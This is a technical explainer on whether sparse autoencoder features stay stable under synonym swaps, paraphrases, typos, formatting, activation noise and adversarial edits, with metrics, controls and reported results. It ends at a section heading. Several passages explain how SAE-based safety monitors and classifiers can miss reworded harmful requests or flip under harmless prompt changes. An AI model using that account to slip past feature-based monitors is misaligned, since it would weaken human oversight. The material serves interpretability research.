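# How stable sparse autoencoder features are under harmless input changes, and how this compares with adversarial changes

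## What sparse autoencoder features are and what it means for them to be stable

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activations of a language model as a short list of active features. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks work internally, turned to SAEs because individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. An SAE feature more often responds to texts that have something recognisable in common, such as harmful requests, so a person or a second language model can label it. People use labelled features to monitor a model, steer its output and trace how it reaches an answer.

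These uses mostly assume that a feature that responds to an idea will still respond when the idea is worded differently. Feature stability is the extent to which this holds. A "harmful requests" feature that is active on one phrasing of a request but inactive on another is of little use for detecting harmful requests in general.

The idea behind SAEs is older than today's language models. Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed keeping only the k highest activations in a network's hidden layer, and tested this on image datasets. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs on language-model activations without labelled data. Anthropic researchers, in *Towards monosemanticity*, split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. At OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues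 (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, scaled SAEs to as many as 16 million features for GPT-4.

### From activations to features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for every token, called the activation and written h. Many SAEs take h from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Because h depends on the token and the text before it, swapping a single word changes h at that position and usually at later positions too.

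The SAE's encoder turns h into a list of feature values z, and its decoder tries to rebuild h from that list:

z = φ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each row of W_enc produces a score for one feature from h, and the bias b_enc raises or lowers that score. The function φ then sets most scores to zero. The features whose scores stay above zero are the active set for that input. The decoder multiplies each active value by that feature's direction in activation space (a column of W_dec), then adds the results and b_dec to get ĥ, an approximation of h. The length of z, called the dictionary width, is usually many times the length of h.

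Training pushes ĥ towards h while keeping the active set small. The standard objective does not measure meaning, and it has no term that rewards an SAE for giving two paraphrases the same features. A feature is therefore one coordinate of z, and researchers have to check after training whether it matches a human concept.

### How the SAE decides which features are active

SAEs differ mainly in φ. The early language-model SAEs used ReLU, which keeps every positive score and replaces every negative one with zero. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain in *Jumping Ahead* that the encoder often gives a feature a low positive score when the thing it stands for is missing, and ReLU lets these false positives through. Lowering the bias removes them but also shrinks the values of features that are present.

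Their remedy, JumpReLU, gives each feature a positive threshold θ which the SAE learns during training:

JumpReLU_θ(s) = s if s is above θ, and 0 otherwise.

A score above the threshold passes through unchanged. The number of active features varies by input, and researchers report its average as L0.

TopK, which Gao and colleagues brought to large SAEs, fixes that number instead by keeping the k highest scores and zeroing the rest. Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, write the rule as a cutoff equal to the kth largest score. This cutoff changes with each input and depends on how all the other features score, whereas a JumpReLU threshold is fixed after training. A variant called BatchTopK shares the budget of active features across a batch of inputs during training and uses an estimated threshold afterwards.

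Gao and colleagues also apply a ReLU after the TopK selection, but say it makes little difference because the k largest scores are almost always positive for sensible values of k. However, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found that in their own, much narrower SAEs, the kth largest score was often negative as k grew. In such an SAE, the ReLU can set a feature to zero even if it is in the top k, so being in the top k does not guarantee that a feature is active.

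A toy SAE with four features and a two-number activation h shows how a feature switches off. The biases are zero and k = 2. A small change in the text moves h from (1.00, 0.49) to (1.00, 0.51), a shift of less than 2% of the length of h.

| Feature | Encoder weights | Score before | Score after | Active before | Active after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.094 | 1.106 | yes | yes |
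| B | (1.0, 0.0) | 1.000 | 1.000 | yes | no |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.992 | 1.008 | no | yes |
| D | (0.0, 1.0) | 0.490 | 0.510 | no | no |

B's score has not changed. It began 0.008 ahead of C's, but C's rose by 0.016, so B's value in z fell from 1.000 to zero. Huang and colleagues describe this effect in real TopK SAEs, where a feature can stop being active because its competitors outrank it, even though the evidence for it is still present. How often such small margins explain lost features is an empirical question.

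JumpReLU would have kept B active here, because B's threshold doesn't depend on C's score. But with a threshold of 0.995, B would switch off if h moved to (0.99, 0.49), which lowers B's score to 0.990. Plain ReLU would keep B active in both cases. Because ReLU's cutoff is zero, a feature that a small change switches off was already close to zero and loses almost nothing, whereas JumpReLU and TopK can drop a feature from a sizeable value to zero in one step. The drawback of ReLU is that it leaves more features active, including all four toy features throughout this example.

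### Where labels come from and what they miss

The features of a newly trained SAE are numbered but not named. To name a feature, researchers collect texts on which it is active and look for what they have in common. When there are millions of features, a language model does this work. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran SAEs over 10 million tokens of text. For each feature, they gave an explainer model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each with the activating tokens highlighted, and the model wrote a short description.

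A feature's label depends on which excerpts the labeling model is given. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the most strongly activating texts tend to be concise and fit those texts, but don't cover the feature's weaker activations. Labels based on excerpts from the whole range of activation strengths cover more, but are sometimes too broad to mean much.

Both ways of sampling share a more basic limit because they only collect excerpts on which the feature was active. They miss any text that expresses the same idea but leaves the feature at zero, however large the collection is. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, use the example of harmful requests. The activating texts may all be harmful requests, but a reader still cannot tell whether the feature responds to all harmful requests or to an arbitrary subset of them.

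Labels tend to be broader than the features they describe. Gao and colleagues describe a case from earlier automated labelling in which a feature was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet an explanation that covered every "stop" scored highly. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the hypothetical case of a feature that responds to "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" never appears anywhere else in the dataset, the label will miss this condition, and so will the check on the label. In an informal test, the same researchers had language models turn some of their descriptions into text-matching rules, then compared these with the real activations. About half the descriptions matched almost perfectly, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

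Sometimes a feature's label is wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a feature that the public feature library Neuronpedia describes as web development instructions. Texts written to fit that description never activated it, but code in the programming language Dart did. Another feature, supposedly for third-person singular verbs, activated on the word "Hates" in film titles. The researchers chose both cases to demonstrate their labelling method, so the cases don't show how common such errors are. Wrong labels can also make a stability test misleading. If someone rewrote sentences about web development and the Dart feature stayed at zero, that result would reflect the wrong label, not the feature's stability.

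Several features can also share the same accurate label. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) reports that, of 722 features annotated by human experts, 82.1% had exactly the same label as at least one other. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features across 18 layers and two models. The 82.1% figure comes from a single-author preprint, and its corpus concentrates on certain grammatical topics, which increases the overlap. But ten of the features, all labelled "she", were at the same site in the network. If a paraphrase switched off one such feature and switched on another, a user reading only the labels would notice no change, while a feature-by-feature comparison would count the first feature as lost.

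A related complication is absorption, where a specialised feature activates in place of a more general one on some inputs. For example, a "maths" feature may stay off on a text about algebra because an "algebra" feature is active instead. The information is still in z, under a different coordinate. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) therefore warn against treating an inactive feature as proof that the information is missing. They regard a feature's label as a hypothesis. Selected activating texts alone support it only weakly, and the support is stronger if the label also predicts activity on unseen texts, including near misses on which the feature should stay off.

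### Harmless changes and adversarial changes

Researchers test stability by changing the input and checking what happens to the features. It matters whether the change keeps the relevant meaning and whether someone chose it for its effect on the features. These two properties can vary separately.

A harmless change is one that a tester means to keep the relevant meaning and chooses without regard to the features. Synonym swaps and ordinary paraphrases are the usual examples. An adversarial change comes out of a search, within some fixed limit, for the change that disturbs the features most. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, write that search for an input x₁ with feature values z₁ as

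maximise d_z(z₁, z₁′) subject to d_x(x₁, x₁′) ≤ ε_x

Here x₁′ is the altered input and z₁′ is its set of feature values. d_z measures how far apart two sets of feature values are, and d_x counts the token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other.

The way a tester selects input changes can make a stable feature look unstable. Suppose a feature stays active under 49 of 50 synonym swaps. A tester who draws swaps at random will find that it stays active 98% of the time. A tester who searches all 50 will find the one that switches it off, and can truthfully report that a single synonym is enough to do so. Both testers used the same texts, so a reader can't tell whether a changed sentence is adversarial from its wording alone, without knowing how the tester chose it.

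The limit on an adversarial search often applies only to the text, not to its meaning. Li and colleagues assume that the distance in meaning between two texts is roughly proportional to the number of edits between them. This is reasonable for many edits but wrong for some, such as adding "not", which can reverse a sentence's meaning with one edit. An adversarial change may therefore keep the meaning, as the worst of the 50 synonyms does, or alter it. An unselected change can also alter the meaning, as a randomly chosen replacement word usually will, and it is then neither harmless nor adversarial in the sense used here.

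The relevant meaning depends on the feature. The film-title feature above ought to switch off when "Hates" becomes "Dislikes", because it responds to the word itself. Lamsiyah and colleagues hold that a feature for a grammatical distinction should survive a change of vocabulary, while a feature for a particular word need not. Huang and colleagues likewise grant that some rarely active features may encode wording that a paraphrase legitimately changes. A feature that switches off under a paraphrase has failed only if it was claimed to represent something the paraphrase kept.

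### Two ways for stability to fail

Li and colleagues imagine a perfect map from each text to the concepts it contains, with a distance d_c between two sets of concepts. Stability can then break down in either direction:

- Similar meanings give different features: d_c is small and d_z is large.
- Different meanings give similar features: d_c is large and d_z is small.

In a monitoring system, the former causes a missed case when a reworded harmful request no longer activates the feature that should flag it. The latter lets a harmful prompt pass as harmless because its features resemble those of an innocent text. The toy SAE has similar versions of both problems. A shift of 0.02 in the second coordinate of h replaced half its active set, while moving that coordinate from 0.49 to −0.10 leaves A and B active as before, though A's value drops.

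Nobody has the perfect concept map, so every real test uses a substitute, such as a paraphrase that people accept as equivalent. Paraphrases and synonyms keep the meaning fixed, so they can only expose features that change when they should not. Finding features that stay the same when they should change requires pairs of texts with different meanings. Tests with paraphrases may measure how often one feature stays active (its feature sensitivity) or how much two inputs' sets of active features overlap.

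Two other lines of research also use the terms "stability" and "robustness". The first concerns whether retraining an SAE from another random seed yields the same features. Paulo and Belrose, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of features were shared across seeds in a 131,000-feature case on Llama 3 8B. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* adds that the features that do recur carry most of the useful signal. Whether a feature recurs across seeds does not establish whether it keeps responding when the input is reworded. The second line of research concerns whether a language model resists attack better with an SAE inserted into it. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, report up to a fivefold drop in successful jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its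 safety rules). This result is about the model's output and does not show whether any feature keeps its meaning.

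## Setting up the test: input changes, measures and controls

To run a stability test, the tester has to choose an input change, confirm that it kept the relevant meaning, decide which tokens to read, pick a measure and add controls. Different choices can produce very different figures for the same SAE.

### Choosing the change

The examples below all start from the sentence "The shop refunded the customer". Suppose the SAE has a feature labelled "refunds".

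| Change | Example | What should stay fixed | What may rightly change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "The store refunded the customer" | Facts, grammar and all other words | Features for the word "shop" |
| Full paraphrase | "The customer got their money back from the shop" | Facts and topic | Features for particular words, word order or grammar |
| New text with the same property | "Airlines must repay passengers for cancelled flights" | Only the property in the label, here refunds | Everything else |
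| Typo or formatting | "The shop refunded the custmoer", or the sentence in capitals | Facts, topic and intended words | Features for spelling, capitals, punctuation or layout |
| Another script or language | "Le magasin a remboursé le client" | Facts and topic | Features for one language, script or word |
| Compatible added word | "The small shop refunded the customer" | Everything the original stated | Features for size may appear, and features for the exact word sequence may go |
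| Random noise added to h | The text stays the same | Everything | Nothing, as far as meaning goes |

The "refunds" feature should survive all seven changes. A feature for the word "shop" should survive the typo in "customer" but not the replacement of "shop" with a synonym, and a feature for the spelling of "customer" should not survive the typo. The tester therefore needs to write down what each feature is supposed to represent before running the test, because deciding afterwards makes it easy to excuse any lost feature as a legitimate change.

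Features for spelling and layout are common enough to affect the results. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that many feature labels describe letter patterns, capitalisation, prefixes, punctuation or short strings of letters, particularly among features that do not recur when an SAE is retrained. A random sample of features will probably include some of these, and a typo test that counts changes in them as failures will make the SAE look less stable than it is.

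The changes also differ in how strictly they test a feature. A synonym swap leaves most of the text intact, so a feature can stay stable by responding to the words that did not change. A full paraphrase leaves fewer of those words. Huang and colleagues told GPT-4o to keep the meaning and approximate length but use different words and sentence structure. Tian and colleagues use a still harder test, new text that shares only the labeled property with the original. This test is also the most vulnerable to wrong labels, like the one on the Dart feature.

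Changing the script without changing the language is a useful middle case. Serbian, for example, is written in both Latin and Cyrillic, so a tester can respell a whole sentence while keeping every word. Translation also changes the vocabulary and grammar. Both changes split the text into different tokens, which makes it harder to choose the token positions at which to read the features.

Adding a word, as in "the small shop", is unusual among these input changes because it alters the meaning by adding information. Features for what the sentence already stated should stay active, but others may become active too.

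Adding random noise to the activation h leaves the text unchanged, so a change in wording can't explain a lost feature. The tester can also set the size of the noise exactly. But random noise is spread across all directions, while a rewording can move h directly along the directions that particular features read. In a space of n dimensions, random noise of length L moves h along any one direction by only about L/√n. The activations of Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 dimensions, so the shift along each feature's direction is about 1/64 of the noise's length. A feature that withstands noise as large as the shift from a typical paraphrase may therefore still be lost under the paraphrase itself.

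A test needs more than one example of each type of change. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, used five ways of making each type of change and three versions of each, which gives fifteen variants per prompt. This design can separate the effect of adding irrelevant context in general from the effect of one irrelevant sentence.

### Checking that the meaning survived

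A language model asked to paraphrase a text may change its meaning. If 10% of the rewrites lose the property that a feature represents, even a perfect feature will switch off on those 10%, so its measured survival rate cannot exceed 90%.

Huang and colleagues reviewed their paraphrases by hand and kept 295 of the 300 they set out to generate. But a review of overall meaning can miss changes that affect a particular feature. One of their published source texts begins with "Story highlights", a phrase from news websites, which the paraphrase omits. A feature for news-site boilerplate should switch off on the paraphrase, even though the rest of the text, about a brother's favourite colour, keeps its meaning.

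Raters should judge the property in question ("Does the second text still mention a refund?") as well as the overall meaning. They should not know whether the feature stayed active, because a rater who knows it was lost may look for a difference in meaning to explain the loss. Including a few pairs with a deliberate change in meaning, such as an added "not", shows how often raters miss such changes. Tian and colleagues had people check whether their generated texts resembled the originals. If there are too many pairs for people to read, a language model can rate them, preferably one that did not write the rewrites and is not being studied.

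A change that is harmless to a human reader can also reduce a model's accuracy. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) added typos to the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. With typos in only 5% of the words, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. GPT-5-thinking-nano, a reasoning model, dropped from 91.3% to 86.5%, even though it seemed to notice the typo in most of its reasoning traces. GPT-4o mini lost 7.3 points at a typo rate of 5% and only another 6.1 when the rate rose to 75%.

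This makes a typo test harder to interpret. If a feature switches off because the model can no longer process the question correctly, the SAE may be accurately reflecting a change in the model. Testers cannot detect this from human ratings alone, so they also need to check the model's answers or activations.

### Choosing where to read the features

An SAE produces a separate set of active features for each token, so a text of 60 tokens has 60 sets. There are four common ways to handle this, each with its own bias.

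In a model that reads from left to right, only the last token has access to the whole text. However, its activation also carries information for predicting the next word, and it will differ between a sentence that ends in "customer" and one that ends in "shop". To reduce this problem, Li and colleagues add the words "The previous sentence is about" to the end of every input and read the features at the new last token. This probably favours features related to the topic, since the model is about to name it, and may miss features that are active only on an individual word or grammatical form. Because the added words are the same for every input, they are also likely to raise the overlap even between unrelated texts.

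**Aligned tokens.** The tester can instead read the features at a word that appears in both versions. Mei and Ma do this, as do Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, who put adjectives before a noun and read the features at the noun. This isolates the effect of the surrounding text, but it also favours stability, because any feature that responds to the word itself is likely to stay active. In a left-to-right model, words after the aligned token cannot affect its features, so a change later in the text would automatically give perfect stability. The method can't be used where the paraphrase has replaced the word.

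Under the **any-token** measure, a feature counts as active if it is active anywhere in the text. This suits paraphrases, which often move an idea to a different place, but it favours long texts. If a feature activates by chance at 1% of tokens, independently at each token, it will appear in about 28% of 32-token texts and 47% of 64-token texts. A paraphrase that is longer than the original can therefore seem to preserve features that it activated by chance. Typos raise a similar problem because a misspelt word often breaks into more tokens than the correct one. Suresh and colleagues avoided this in one experiment by training a small model that reads single characters and using only typos that kept the word's length.

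A tester can average h across the text and run the SAE once on the result, as Huang and colleagues do. This method is biased against features that respond to a single word. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 0.5 and scores 2.0 on one token out of ten and zero on the others. The encoder's scores are linear in h, so the feature scores 0.2 on the averaged activation and is off. Features with a moderate score throughout the text are more likely to stay on. Most SAEs also learn from single-token activations, so an averaged activation differs from their training inputs. Running the SAE on each token and then averaging the feature values avoids both problems, but almost every feature that appears anywhere in the text will then have a value above zero.

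On the same pair of texts, a "refunds" feature could easily pass a stability test that checks whether it activates at any token, but fail one that uses its average activation across all tokens. Results are comparable only if the testers read the features in the same place.

### Measuring the difference

Let A be the active set on the original text x, and A′ the active set on the changed text x′. |A| is the number of features in A, A ∩ A′ is the set of features in both, and A ∪ A′ is the set of features in either.

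The overlap ratio compares the strongest features. I_k(z) is the set of the k features with the highest values:

overlap ratio = |I_k(z) ∩ I_k(z′)| / k

Jaccard similarity divides the shared features by all the features that are active on at least one of the texts:

J = |A ∩ A′| / |A ∪ A′|

The lost-feature rate is the share of the original features that are no longer active:

lost rate = (|A| − |A ∩ A′|) / |A|

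Suppose ten features are active before the change and ten after it, and seven are the same. The overlap ratio at k = 10 is 7/10 = 0.70. Thirteen different features are active in total, so the Jaccard similarity is 7/13 ≈ 0.54. Three of the original ten are no longer active, so the lost rate is 3/10 = 0.30. The same result can therefore be reported as 70%, 54% or 30%, depending on the measure.

When both sets have the same size, the Jaccard similarity follows from the overlap o through J = o/(2 − o). When the sizes differ, the measures can come apart:

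| Active before | Active after | Shared | Jaccard | Lost rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 7 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 15 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 7 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

In the second row, every original feature remained, yet the Jaccard similarity is lower than in the third row, where three disappeared. This is because Jaccard similarity penalises new features as well as lost ones. That penalty is reasonable for a paraphrase, which should add no features, but an added adjective should introduce some, so Bolik and colleagues use the lost rate for their adjective test. They also point out that a TopK SAE cannot pass such a test perfectly, because each new feature has to replace an old one.

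The overlap ratio depends on k. In the second row, the overlap at k = 10 could be anything from 0.50 to 1.00, depending on how many of the five new features are among the ten strongest. Anyone who reports an overlap ratio therefore needs to state how they set k.

These measures describe a whole text. Feature sensitivity describes one feature across many texts. Huang and colleagues write it, following Tian and colleagues, as

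S_i = average, over texts x on which feature i is active, of P(i is active on x′)

where x′ is a randomly drawn paraphrase of x. Say that feature i is active on four texts, each with three paraphrases, and stays active on 3, 3, 2 and 0 of them. The four survival rates are 1, 1, 0.67 and 0, so S_i = 0.67. An overlap ratio would not reveal that one text accounts for most of the failures, and neither does S_i unless the tester also reports the four rates.

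Like any measure based on paraphrases, feature sensitivity cannot show that a feature is active too often, because a feature that is active on every text has a sensitivity of 1. The test therefore also needs texts that lack the property the feature is supposed to represent.

All of the measures so far treat a feature as on or off. A fall from 5.0 to 0.1 counts as survival, while a fall from 0.1 to zero counts as a loss. The change in activation strength keeps this information:

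Δ_i = z_i(x′) − z_i(x)

Averaging Δ_i across many changes can hide large movements because rises and falls cancel. Mei and Ma instead average the absolute values and keep only the features that move repeatedly in one direction. With five observations and their illustrative thresholds of 0.8, a feature qualifies only if it moves the same way in at least four. They rank the qualifying features by the average size of the change and take the mean for the top group. This method identifies features that a type of change affects systematically, but it does not measure how many features stay active, since a feature can move substantially without switching off.

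None of these numbers measures how much meaning is preserved, so a Jaccard similarity of 0.54 does not mean that 54% of the meaning survived. Bolik and colleagues compared the Jaccard similarity between a category, such as birds, and each of its members, such as robins or penguins, with people's ratings of how typical that member is. For most categories, the correlation was around zero. Clustering words by shared features partly recovered human categories, but the best result was worse than the best from the model's ordinary word embeddings.

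### Adding a floor and other controls

Li and colleagues found an overlap of 66% to 73% after a single synonym swap. Whether that is high depends on how much the active sets of two unrelated texts would overlap, because some features are active on nearly every text and will appear in both sets regardless of meaning.

The simplest chance floor assumes that each text activates a random set of k features from a dictionary of width d. The expected overlap is then k/d, and the Jaccard similarity is about k/(2d − k). For an SAE with k = 256 and d = 2,048, *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (Baker and Li, 2025) gives a chance Jaccard of 0.067, which corresponds to an overlap of 0.125.

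Real features are not equally common, so the true floor can be far higher than random selection implies. In Huang and colleagues' widest GPT-2 SAE (k = 128, d = 12,288), random selection would preserve about 1% of the active features. They report that 69.0% survived a true paraphrase, which was 23.8 percentage points better than for a mismatched one (a paraphrase of some other text). If this is a simple difference, about 45% survived the mismatched paraphrase, so the floor in this test was about 45% rather than 1%. Their averaging over tokens may have raised this figure, because it favours features that are present throughout a text.

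To take account of the floor f, the tester can rescale the overlap o:

rescaled overlap = (o − f) / (1 − f)

A rescaled value of 1 means the active features did not change, and 0 means the two versions are no more alike than unrelated texts. An overlap of 0.70 becomes 0.63 if the floor is 0.20, and 0.40 if the floor is 0.50. For Huang and colleagues' SAE, a survival rate of 0.69 becomes about 0.43. The rescaled value is easier to compare across SAEs, but the original score and the floor should appear next to it, because a small error in a high floor changes the result a lot.

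A fair floor for overlap would come from random unrelated pairs of similar length and format, read at the same tokens as the test pairs. Li and colleagues chose pairs whose initial overlap was below 0.30, or 0.35 for the smaller Gemma model, because they wanted clearly different targets for their attacks. Those values can't serve as a floor because they are cut-offs used to select the pairs.

A synonym swap changes only one word, so replacing that same word with a random one is a closer comparison than using an unrelated text. If replacing "shop" with "store" gives an overlap of 0.70 and replacing it with "violin" gives 0.45, the features distinguish a harmless edit from a meaningful one. If the random word gives 0.69, they mostly reflect that something in the text has changed.

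Two more controls use h to separate the SAE's behaviour from the model's. One is the relative shift, ‖h′ − h‖/‖h‖, which is the distance between the two activations as a fraction of the original's length. In the toy SAE described earlier, a shift of less than 2% replaced half of the active set, which suggests that the SAE's selection step was responsible. If h moves by 60%, the model itself represents the two texts differently, and even a perfect SAE should produce different features.

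The tester can train a linear probe to check whether h still contains the concept, which the size of the shift does not show. The probe is a simple classifier that predicts from h whether a property is present. Li and colleagues trained probes for four properties, including whether a prompt was harmful and whether a news title was about business. Each was at least 90% accurate on the original texts. On 600 altered texts per probe, the probes missed the property 0 to 4.5 percentage points more often, so h still contained most of the information. Li and colleagues ran this control only on adversarial changes, not in their synonym test.

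A probe for a broad property is a lenient check, because a text can still be recognisably about business after losing its mention of a refund. The best probe is trained to detect the property the feature is supposed to represent. If that probe still detects the property when the feature is off, the model has kept the information but the feature fails to reflect it.

Averages can also hide the features that fail most. In Huang and colleagues' widest GPT-2 SAE, sensitivity was 0.956 for common features (active on at least half of a sample of activations) but 0.585 for rare ones (active on between 0.5% and 5%). If a text had 20 common features and five rare ones, the average survival rate would be (20 × 0.956 + 5 × 0.585)/25 = 0.88, even though the rare features would vanish about 40% of the time. Rare features are often the ones people want, because a feature active on half of all text cannot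 identify anything specific.

The result is different if each feature gets equal weight, however often it is active. The same SAE had 2,599 rare features, 511 of medium frequency and 24 common ones, and weighting by those counts gives an average sensitivity of about 0.59. This average excludes another 8,758 features, nearly three quarters of those that were active at least once, because they were active too seldom for a reliable estimate. A useful report gives results by frequency group, with the number of features in each group and the number excluded.

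The choice of texts can matter as much. The same trained SAEs had a rare-feature sensitivity of 0.585 on one collection of 148 text pairs and 0.467 on a second collection of 1,712. Rewriting a few texts many times would not have revealed this difference. Variants of one prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so error bars should be based on variation between original texts. Mei and Ma do this by resampling whole prompts instead of individual variants.

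### Results for typos, formatting and added words

Suresh and colleagues found that typos make more features active. They first tested a 25-million-parameter GPT-2 model trained on simple children's stories without typos. They put one typo into a growing share of the words and counted how many different features were active anywhere in the text. When every word had a typo, the count in layer 6 had risen by nearly 30%. An SAE on Llama 3.1 8B also showed more active features as they added typos to MMLU questions.

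They call the extra features spurious concepts. This is plausible for the small model, because neither it nor its SAE was trained on misspelt text, so nothing in training would have produced a feature for it. Llama's training data contained many typos, so some of its new features might correctly represent a misspelling. The researchers chose SAEs with no fixed limit on the number of active features so that the count could vary. The SAEs they trained themselves used ReLU, which lets weak false positives through, so part of the increase may consist of features that are barely active.

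The number of active features does not show how many of the original ones stayed active. If it rises from ten to thirteen, all ten original features might still be active, giving a lost rate of zero, or all thirteen might be new. The experiment shows that typos change which features are active, but not whether a "refunds" feature would still activate on a misspelt refund request.

Mei and Ma provide the broadest evidence on formatting and context changes. They ran 1,000 English prompts through 27 pretrained SAEs on eight language models, including versions of GPT-2, Pythia, Gemma, Mistral and Llama. Two of their six types of change were local edits to punctuation or wording. The other four altered the surrounding context or the presentation, for example by adding an irrelevant sentence or a format wrapper around the request. They read the features at a token in the part of the prompt that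 stayed the same.

Changes to context and presentation moved features more than local edits in all 27 SAEs. The researchers divided each SAE's six results by their average, and the gap between the two groups was then 0.874. Because the six scaled results average 1, this gap implies a value of about 1.29 for context and presentation changes and 0.42 for local edits, a threefold difference. The difference also held for all 1,000 prompts when the results were combined across SAEs.

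The movements were also repeatable. When Mei and Ma selected features on some variants and tested them on others, the features moved in the expected direction 95.2% of the time, compared with 75.8% for random features from the same pool. The effects of these harmless changes therefore do not average out like random noise. If a team always uses the same prompt template, that template may push certain features up or down on every input.

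In a second experiment, Mei and Ma trained linear safety classifiers on the SAE features of Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, then kept the classifiers fixed while they changed the prompts. A feature's effect on the classifier's score is its weight multiplied by the change in its activation. Among features with similar weights, those that moved repeatedly had a larger average effect than the others, at 0.240 against 0.022 in Gemma and 0.370 against 0.022 in Llama. As few as 20 features per case accounted for 43% of the total effect in Gemma and 56% in Llama, counting both increases and decreases in the score.

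Whether a shift in feature activations changes the classifier's decision depends on how close the prompt was to the threshold. Repeated errors were easier to predict using both this starting distance and the effects of the shifting features than using the distance alone. The prediction score, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.863 to 0.935 for Gemma and from 0.901 to 0.958 for Llama. A feature can therefore contribute to a monitor's errors while staying active, which an overlap ratio would not detect.

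One way to measure stability is to add words to an input and count the features that are lost. Bolik and colleagues built 200 sequences such as "shovel", "yellow shovel" and so on, up to five adjectives, and placed each phrase in the sentence "This is a …". They reasoned that a yellow shovel is no less a shovel. However, typically 20% to 60% of the original features were no longer active at the noun. This share rose with each adjective and was often higher in deeper layers, and the broad pattern held across models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

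This is a large loss for a change that leaves the noun in place, especially since reading at an aligned token favours stability. Some of the loss may be legitimate, because a feature for a noun that directly follows "a" should switch off when an adjective comes between them. SAEs can score well on this measure. In a synthetic setting where Bolik and colleagues knew the true features, sufficiently wide SAEs kept nearly all of the expected ones when two features occurred together. Something about real language-model activations, or how SAEs represent them, prevents the same result.

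### Results for activation noise

There is less evidence on ordinary noise. The most detailed measurements come from Baker and Li, who studied variational SAEs. In this design, the encoder gives each feature a mean and a spread instead of a single score, draws a random value from that distribution, and then selects the active features. This randomness was meant to discourage the SAE from learning fragile distinctions.

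With TopK selection, the noise changed most of the active set. Baker and Li ran the same token through the same SAE twice, so only the random draws differed. The Jaccard similarity between the two active sets ranged from 0.075 at the highest noise level to 0.292 at the lowest, compared with 0.067 expected by chance. This means the two passes shared 14% to 45% of their active features. In one of these SAEs, 71% of the selected features were outside the top 256 it would have chosen without noise.

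The reason is that the scores are close together. In an ordinary TopK SAE trained on the same activations, the median gap between the last selected feature and the first rejected one was 0.0001. The smallest noise that the variational design allowed was about 0.05, roughly 500 times the gap. BatchTopK did no better, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.076 to 0.210. JumpReLU, which compares each feature with its own threshold, reached 0.71 to 0.72 (an overlap of about 83%) in the runs where its number of active features stayed near the target.

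The contrast supports the idea that competition for a fixed number of places makes features fragile. However, the numbers do not apply to everyday use, because Baker and Li added the noise to the SAE's own scores rather than to h, trained the SAEs with that noise present, and used a single layer of one very small language model. Their experiment does not measure how often an ordinary pretrained SAE would lose features with a realistic amount of noise added to h.

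Theory gives some idea of what to expect. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, models h as a sum of feature directions a_j, each multiplied by its strength x_j, plus noise. Reading feature i by projecting h onto its direction gives

score_i = x_i + Σ_{j≠i} x_j⟨a_i, a_j⟩ + ⟨a_i, noise⟩

The brackets measure how much two vectors point the same way. The middle term is interference. There are more features than dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles, and each active feature slightly changes the scores of the others. A feature stays on the same side of the cutoff as long as interference and noise together are smaller than the distance between its true strength and the cutoff, so a text with heavy interference leaves less room for noise.

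The number of active features matters more in this model than the width of the dictionary. If feature directions are random, quadrupling the number of active features doubles the typical interference. Widening the dictionary from 16,384 to 131,072 features lowers the noise that Vompa's guarantee allows by only about 7%, for a 5% risk that noise exceeds its share of the tolerance. These figures are only a guide to the trend, because related features often point in similar directions in practice. They suggest that a noise test should report how many features were active on each text, since noise that is harmless when few features are active may be damaging when many are.

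## Testing whether a single feature keeps firing on similar text

Tian and colleagues built a test of feature sensitivity that can cover thousands of features. They have a language model write new texts of the same kind as those that activate a feature, rather than paraphrase an existing one.

They run the SAE over two million tokens of text and, whenever a feature is active on a token, save that token with the ten tokens on either side. For each feature, they keep the ten excerpts with the strongest activation and five more drawn at random with a preference for stronger activations. GPT-4.1-mini receives all 15 excerpts, with the activating tokens marked, and writes ten new texts at once. The feature's sensitivity score is the share of these ten texts on which it is active.

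The prompt to GPT-4.1-mini doesn't include the feature's label, so a wrong label, like the Dart feature's, can't distort the score. In early trials, adding an automatic label to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. Tian and colleagues think this happened because some labels were too general.

### Sensitivity scores and the human check

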